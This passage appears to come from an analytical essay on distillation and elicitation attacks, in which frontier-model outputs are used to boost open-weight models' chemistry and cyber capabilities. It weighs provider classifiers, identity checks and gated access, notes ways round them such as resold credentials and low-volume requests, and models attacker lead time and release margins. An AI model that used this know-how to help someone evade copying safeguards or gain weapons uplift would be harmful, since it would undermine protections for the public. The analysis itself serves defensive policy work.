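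Independent researchers extracted reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July, according to Tom's Hardware's account of their paper. After the companies acknowledged the researchers' report, the same attacks no longer worked. This confirms that the companies fixed those weaknesses, but not that their defences would stop new methods.

The defences also have drawbacks. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue, and some customers have had to adapt their software. It reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its classifiers, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million legitimate ones. If only one request in 10,000 were an extraction attempt (an invented figure), a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would block about ten legitimate requests for every extraction attempt. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has charged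 for some blocked requests since September, so customers may be charged for legitimate requests that were blocked by mistake.

### Would they stop a small dataset of harmless answers?

Defenses against large distillation campaigns would probably not stop an elicitation attack, which can work with far less data. The dataset in the chemistry experiment had about 5,000 answers, while Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges to the three companies. Cutting those campaigns by 99% would still leave 160,000 exchanges, enough for 32 datasets of that size. An elicitation attack also doesn't need protected reasoning, since the student models in that experiment learned from finished answers. The reported cuts therefore measure protection against a different kind of copying.

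Anthropic lists three signs of a distillation campaign: massive volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is valuable for training. A few thousand questions about harmless chemicals would lack the volume but might look repetitive. A classifier that searched for repetition would also flag a chemical company working through a list of compounds, or a researcher building a test of chemistry skills. In February, Anthropic said it was also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. That would address the attack more directly, but Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences of this kind fail after the student model undergoes further reinforcement learning.

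Defences against large campaigns may still reduce misuse indirectly, because an attacker without the skill or patience to fine-tune a model can download one from a company that has already copied a frontier model. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains from copying, others can freely distil from its models. As with GLM-5.3, it is not known whether large-scale copying has made open-weight models much more dangerous. If it has, reducing such copying by 90% or more would slow the increase in danger, and could do more good than stopping a few small attacks.

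### Identity checks and gated access

Anthropic has strengthened its checks on educational, security research and startup accounts, which distillation campaigns had most often exploited. Many of the people with the best reasons to ask for scientific help also use these accounts. Toner (2026) describes a general trade-off between preventing misuse and making a product easy to use. The trade-off is especially sharp here because the attacker wants answers to harmless questions.

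Identity checks work poorly against organised copying. CNAS describes a market of resellers who sell access under other people's credentials. One reseller lists banned accounts as an ordinary business expense. When a customer uses Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic may see little or none of the traffic. A small group might lack these connections, but it might pass a check honestly, since a real chemist with a university address can ask about harmless chemicals. A verified identity would mainly help investigators afterwards, and might deter people who fear being investigated. But every customer would give up some privacy, and people without the right documents would lose access.

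Gated access goes further by limiting a capability to users the developer has vetted. In cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks, while vetted partners evaluated its safety. After that, anyone could download the model.

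The chemistry series roughly shows what a scientific gate could achieve. Suppose Anthropic had given Claude 4 Opus's detailed organic chemistry answers only to vetted users, and answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's quality to everyone else. An attacker without access to those detailed answers would have got little more than half the uplift, and would have had to wait for a better public source. But students and small companies would have had chemistry help almost a year out of date. As the subject comparison showed, the restriction would also have had to cover nearly all of organic chemistry.

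The gate would also fail if anyone who passed the vetting leaked the answers. A set of 5,000 answers is a small file, and once leaked it could be used to train any number of student models. Other developers would need similar restrictions, because an attacker can use any source of the same quality, including an open-weight model, which nobody can gate.

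## What the trends imply for future open-weight models

Restricting Claude 4 Opus's chemistry answers to vetted users would have kept answers of that quality from everyone else only until someone published an open-weight model that could match them. That delay depends on the open-weight lag, which is how long the best open-weight models take to reach the measured capability of the best closed model. The lag also limits what an attacker can gain from distillation, because it determines how far the source model can be ahead of the student.

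### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best models of any kind by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it. The lag is the time since that date.

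This is a lenient standard, since the open-weight model only had to score higher in 5% of the simulations that Edwards and Emberson used to estimate the uncertainty. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. (A later estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024.) At 15 points a year, the score rises 5 points in four months and 7.5 in six, so the stricter lag fits the measured gap much better. Even that lag may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

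The gap also changes quickly. By Epoch AI's scores, GLM-5.2 was about 10 points behind the best closed model when it came out in June 2026, and Kimi K3 was about 5 points behind a month later. The website Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, now lists the frontier at 174, up from 162 in June. That is about 17 points above Kimi K3's score of 157, though newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 may have narrowed the gap.

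An open-weight model can lag the frontier by only a few months and still score well below it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But the frontier had advanced so much in those months that the best closed model scored 60.

Most measurements of dangerous skills are in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. The Decoder reports a separate estimate by Lyptus Research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* contains the most recent figure, which is for GLM-5.3.

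| Capability | Open-weight models | Lag in months | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| General | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter standard) | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Cyber | Early 2026 | 5.7 | Lyptus Research |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

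AISI's figures suggest that the cyber lag narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. However, GLM-5.2 had caught up only with closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether later open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, though it comes from a different set of tests.

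No one seems to have published a comparable estimate of the lag for chemistry or biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. The four-month figure is therefore only a stand-in for the lag in those fields, where the evidence on elicitation attacks is strongest.

### A model of the lead time

The definition of PGR can be rearranged to predict the score of a tuned open-weight model:

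$$D = B + p\,(C - B)$$

*B* is the open-weight model's score before fine-tuning, and *D* is its score after. *C* is the score of the frontier model that supplies the training data, and *p* is the share of the gap between *B* and *C* that fine-tuning recovers.

With a lag of four months and growth of 15 points a year, the gap is 5 points. If *p* is 0.4, roughly the result of the main chemistry experiment, fine-tuning adds 2 points. Open-weight models improving at the same rate as the frontier would gain those 2 points anyway in 1.6 months, so the attacker gets that capability only that much earlier. If the gap is instead the measured 8 points, fine-tuning adds 3.2 points, and the attacker gets the capability about 2.6 months early.

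When both kinds of model improve at the same rate, the lead time is *p* times the lag, whatever that rate is. Faster progress adds more points per month but doesn't change the lead time.

| Lag | Lead time if *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.2 months | 0.8 months | 1.4 months |
| 4 months | 0.4 months | 1.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 7 months | 0.7 months | 2.8 months | 4.9 months |
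| 12 months | 1.2 months | 4.8 months | 8.4 months |

The bottom row roughly describes an attacker who has only a consumer graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for such hardware matched the frontier within a year. Epoch's newer scores show a similar delay. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a fairly small model from April 2026, scored 145, about what the best closed models scored in spring 2025. Distillation helps this attacker more than it helps one who can run the largest open-weight models, but the resulting model is still worse.

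If open-weight and frontier models improve at different rates, the lag changes over time. The next table shows scores after two years, with today's best open-weight model set at 0 and today's frontier at 8. It assumes the frontier gains 15 points a year and *p* stays at 0.4.

| Yearly gain of open-weight models | Untuned model | Frontier | Uplift | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points (lag holds) | 30 | 38 | 3.2 | 33.2 |
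| 12 points (lag widens) | 24 | 38 | 5.6 | 29.6 |
| 18 points (lag narrows) | 36 | 38 | 0.8 | 36.8 |
| None (attacker keeps today's model) | 0 | 38 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

Uplift is largest in the bottom row, where the attacker's model is weakest, and smallest in the third row, where it is strongest. In this calculation, each point of open-weight progress adds 0.6 points to the tuned model, and each point of frontier progress adds 0.4. As long as *p* is below one half, the attacker benefits more from a better open-weight model than from an equal improvement in the frontier model.

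The growth in uplift from a wider lag also depends on *p* holding steady. If *p* fell from 0.4 to 0.23 as the gap grew from 8 points to 14, the uplift would stay at 3.2 points.

### How reliable is the 40%?

The value of 0.4 is the least well supported number in these calculations. It comes from one chemistry study with a student model released in 2024. Epoch's scores also give some reason to think that *p* falls when the source is much stronger than the student.

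On Epoch's index, Llama 3.3 70B scores 127.4, which is 2.6 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6 points behind Claude 4 Opus, which scores 143.0. If skill at the weapons tasks rose in step with the index, Llama's skill gap to Claude 4 Opus is six times its gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The student closed 71.1% of the smaller gap, which would be about 12% of the larger one. Llama's score is uncertain, but even at the bottom of its 90% interval, the share would be about 25%, well below the original 38.8%.

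Skill at the weapons tasks may not have risen that fast, because the index measures many other skills. Much of its recent growth also coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which may have improved more at mathematics and code than at writing laboratory procedures. Still, 12% of a four-month lag is about half a month, so the lead time could be much shorter than the simple calculation gives.

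A different student or skill could change *p* in either direction. OpenAI tried to improve gpt-oss with a stronger model's cyber solutions and saw no gain, which corresponds to a *p* of about zero. A more capable student might learn more from a frontier model than Llama did, or it might already have most of the ability that training on the harmless answers could add.

### Will better source models lift open-weight models to the frontier?

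If fine-tuning recovers a steady share of the gap, a better source always makes a better student, but the tuned model remains (1 − *p*)(*C* − *B*) behind its source and reaches the frontier only if *p* reaches 1. With *p* at 0.4, the tuned model falls another 6 points behind for every 10 points the frontier gains on the untuned student. The chemistry series seemed to show open-weight models catching up because it measured every result against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A limit on what the student can learn would make *p* fall as the source improved, and the tuned model would fall behind faster.

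The gains are also too narrow for the student to catch up in general. Even within chemistry, they depended heavily on the subject of the training data, so a dataset that greatly improves one skill may leave the student's other skills almost unchanged.

This protects against some kinds of misuse better than others. An attacker who wants help with one technique may not mind that the model is mediocre at everything else, but a long computer attack combines many skills. On AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh of 32 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell from this whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. More cyber training data would help with a lack of cyber skill, but perhaps not with trouble sustaining a plan.

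Repeated distillation could close most of the gap if each round recovered the same share of what remained. At 40% per round, two rounds would recover 64% and five would recover 92%. CNAS describes a similar process at companies that build their own models, in which gains from one round of training feed into the next model's pre-training and the stronger model then learns more from the following round.

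But each round takes time, and frontier models keep improving in the meantime. A developer who relied entirely on distillation and completed a round every three months would recover 40% of the gap each time, while the frontier gained another 3.75 points between rounds. The gap would settle at about 9 points before each round and 6 after it. With a round every six months, it would settle at about 19 points before and 11 after. More frequent rounds narrow the gap but don't close it, even on the generous assumption that every round works equally well. A small group that repeats an elicitation attack with the same kind of data would probably do worse, since performance on some of the weapons tasks stopped improving after 500 examples.

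### If open-weight models catch up anyway, does distillation matter?

The opposite argument is that open-weight models will soon reach any given capability level without distillation, so reaching it slightly earlier hardly matters. This is partly right for a harm whose difficulty doesn't change. If the yearly risk is constant once a capable open-weight model exists, getting that model 1.6 months early adds 1.6 months of risk in total, or about 13% of one year's risk.

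A few months may matter more in cybersecurity. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If *p* is 0.4, an elicitation attack would cut preparation time from four to seven months to between 2.4 and 4.2 months. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. If attackers get such a model two months earlier, they can use every suitable fix published in those two months to build an attack.

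Open-weight models also may not catch up at the same speed in every field. Developers compete mainly on skills that customers pay for, and they can filter dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. An open-weight model could then be four months behind in general but two years behind in a dangerous part of chemistry or biology. If distillation still recovered 40% of that two-year gap, the lead time would be almost ten months. Distillation could also undo some of the benefit of the filtering.

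Small gains also matter more as models approach a dangerous level. In the example where the lag holds, open-weight models gain 30 points over two years while the uplift stays at 3.2. That is a good reason to attribute most of the growth in danger to open-weight progress, but the 3.2 points could still determine when a tuned model becomes dangerous.

The biggest problem with the argument that open-weight models are catching up anyway is that distillation may already be one of the reasons. The best open-weight model in July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 129 points by Epoch's measure. Two years later Kimi K3 scored 157, a gain of about 14 points a year, which is almost exactly the frontier's pace. CNAS argues that copying American models has made China's developers an "even faster follower".

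If open-weight models would have gained 12 points a year without copying, rather than 15, an initial gap of 8 points would have grown to 14 in two years. Copying would then account for 6 points, or nearly five months of progress. The lead-time model would leave out all 6 points because it treats the untuned model's score as unaffected by distillation.

Outsiders can't tell whether distillation contributes 6 points or close to zero, because they can't separate its effect from the other causes of progress. Anyone who expects open-weight models to keep pace without distillation is also making a claim about how much it contributes, with no better evidence.

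### When the frontier is far past a danger threshold

Kaunismaa and colleagues make a narrower claim about danger thresholds, which a tuned model could pass without ever coming close to the frontier. In the simple model, the tuned student reaches a threshold *T* when

$$C - T \geq \frac{1-p}{p}\,(T - B)$$

If *p* is 0.4, the frontier has to be 1.5 points above the threshold for every point the untuned student is below it. This rises to 4 points if *p* is 0.2, and 9 points if *p* is 0.1.

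At the measured gap of 8 points, an open-weight model fine-tuned on frontier outputs crosses the threshold when the same model without fine-tuning is 3.2 points below it and the frontier model is 4.8 points above it. Crossing this way doesn't require the frontier model to be far above the threshold, but fine-tuning adds little, since the next open-weight models would cross without it about 2.6 months later.

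The claim matters more after a sudden jump at the frontier. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. If open-weight models were normally six months behind, such a jump would temporarily put them 13 months behind. At a *p* of 0.4, the lead time from distillation would rise from 2.4 months to 5.2. But if the wider gap reduced *p* to 0.18, the lead time would be roughly unchanged.

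The threshold argument therefore depends on *p* staying high when the gap is wide, which is when a student is most likely to have trouble learning from the source. If a particular student has a ceiling below the threshold, no improvement at the frontier will take it across.

Attackers can also switch to a newer student. If the danger threshold were 150 on Epoch's index, a figure chosen only for illustration, the source would have to score about 184 to raise Llama 3.3 70B to that level with a *p* of 0.4. No model has reached 184, but an attacker could download GLM-5.2, which already scores 152. Keeping an old student and waiting for a better source makes sense mainly for an attacker with limited hardware, or in a field where developers deliberately keep newer open-weight models weak.

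### Testing a model before release

A developer who tests an open-weight model for uplift before publishing it has to allow for the model later being fine-tuned on outputs from better source models. The simple model gives a rough idea of how much to allow.

If *p* is 0.4 and the frontier gains 15 points a year, the score an attacker can get from the same published model rises by 6 points a year. A model that scores 95 after fine-tuning at release, against a threshold of 100, would cross it ten months later. The developer can allow for this with a margin:

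$$\text{margin} = p \times g \times (H + J)$$

Here *g* is the frontier's growth per year, *H* is the number of years the safety judgment should cover, and *J* allows for a sudden jump ahead of the trend. For one year plus a seven-month jump, the margin is about 9.5 points, so the developer would publish only if the tuned model scored below 90.5.

A developer could estimate the growth in a model's tuned score directly instead of borrowing *p* from the chemistry study. For example, it could fine-tune copies of the release candidate on outputs from several generations of source models and plot the tuned scores against the sources' release dates. If the score rose by 3 points with each half-year of source progress, a year's margin would be 6 points, assuming the trend continued. The developer would have to run the test separately for each dangerous field.

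A margin of 9.5 points equals nearly eight months of open-weight progress at the current rate, so researchers and companies would have to wait that much longer for new models. Most of them would never have misused the models. If other developers used no margin, attackers would use those developers' models instead.

How far ahead the developer should look depends on what the test is for. If the aim is to avoid adding to the risk from other open-weight models, a short period may be enough. With a four-month lag, steady progress and a *p* of 0.4, the newest untuned open-weight model overtakes the old tuned one in less than three months. If the aim is to keep the model itself below a fixed threshold, no period is long enough, because anyone with a copy can fine-tune it on any future source.

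Further training and larger token budgets can make a test out of date, as can the source model. KrASIA reports that, in Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3, built from the same base model about two months later, scored 54.4%. Few attackers could match Z.ai's further training, but a test of GLM-5.2 as released would have badly underestimated what its base model could do after more training. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle cyber tasks that take humans 3.1 hours when limited to two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when limited to ten million. A year after a model's release, an attacker may be able to afford a larger token budget than the tester used.

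Kaunismaa and colleagues also advise defenders to reassess the uplift frequently. A later check can show whether the original margin was large enough and whether the next model needs a bigger one, though it can't undo the release of the weights. The developer of a new source model is well placed to run this check because it has the model before attackers do. It could fine-tune the leading open-weight models on harmless outputs from the new model before launch. If one crossed a threshold, the developer could still delay the source model or restrict access to it.
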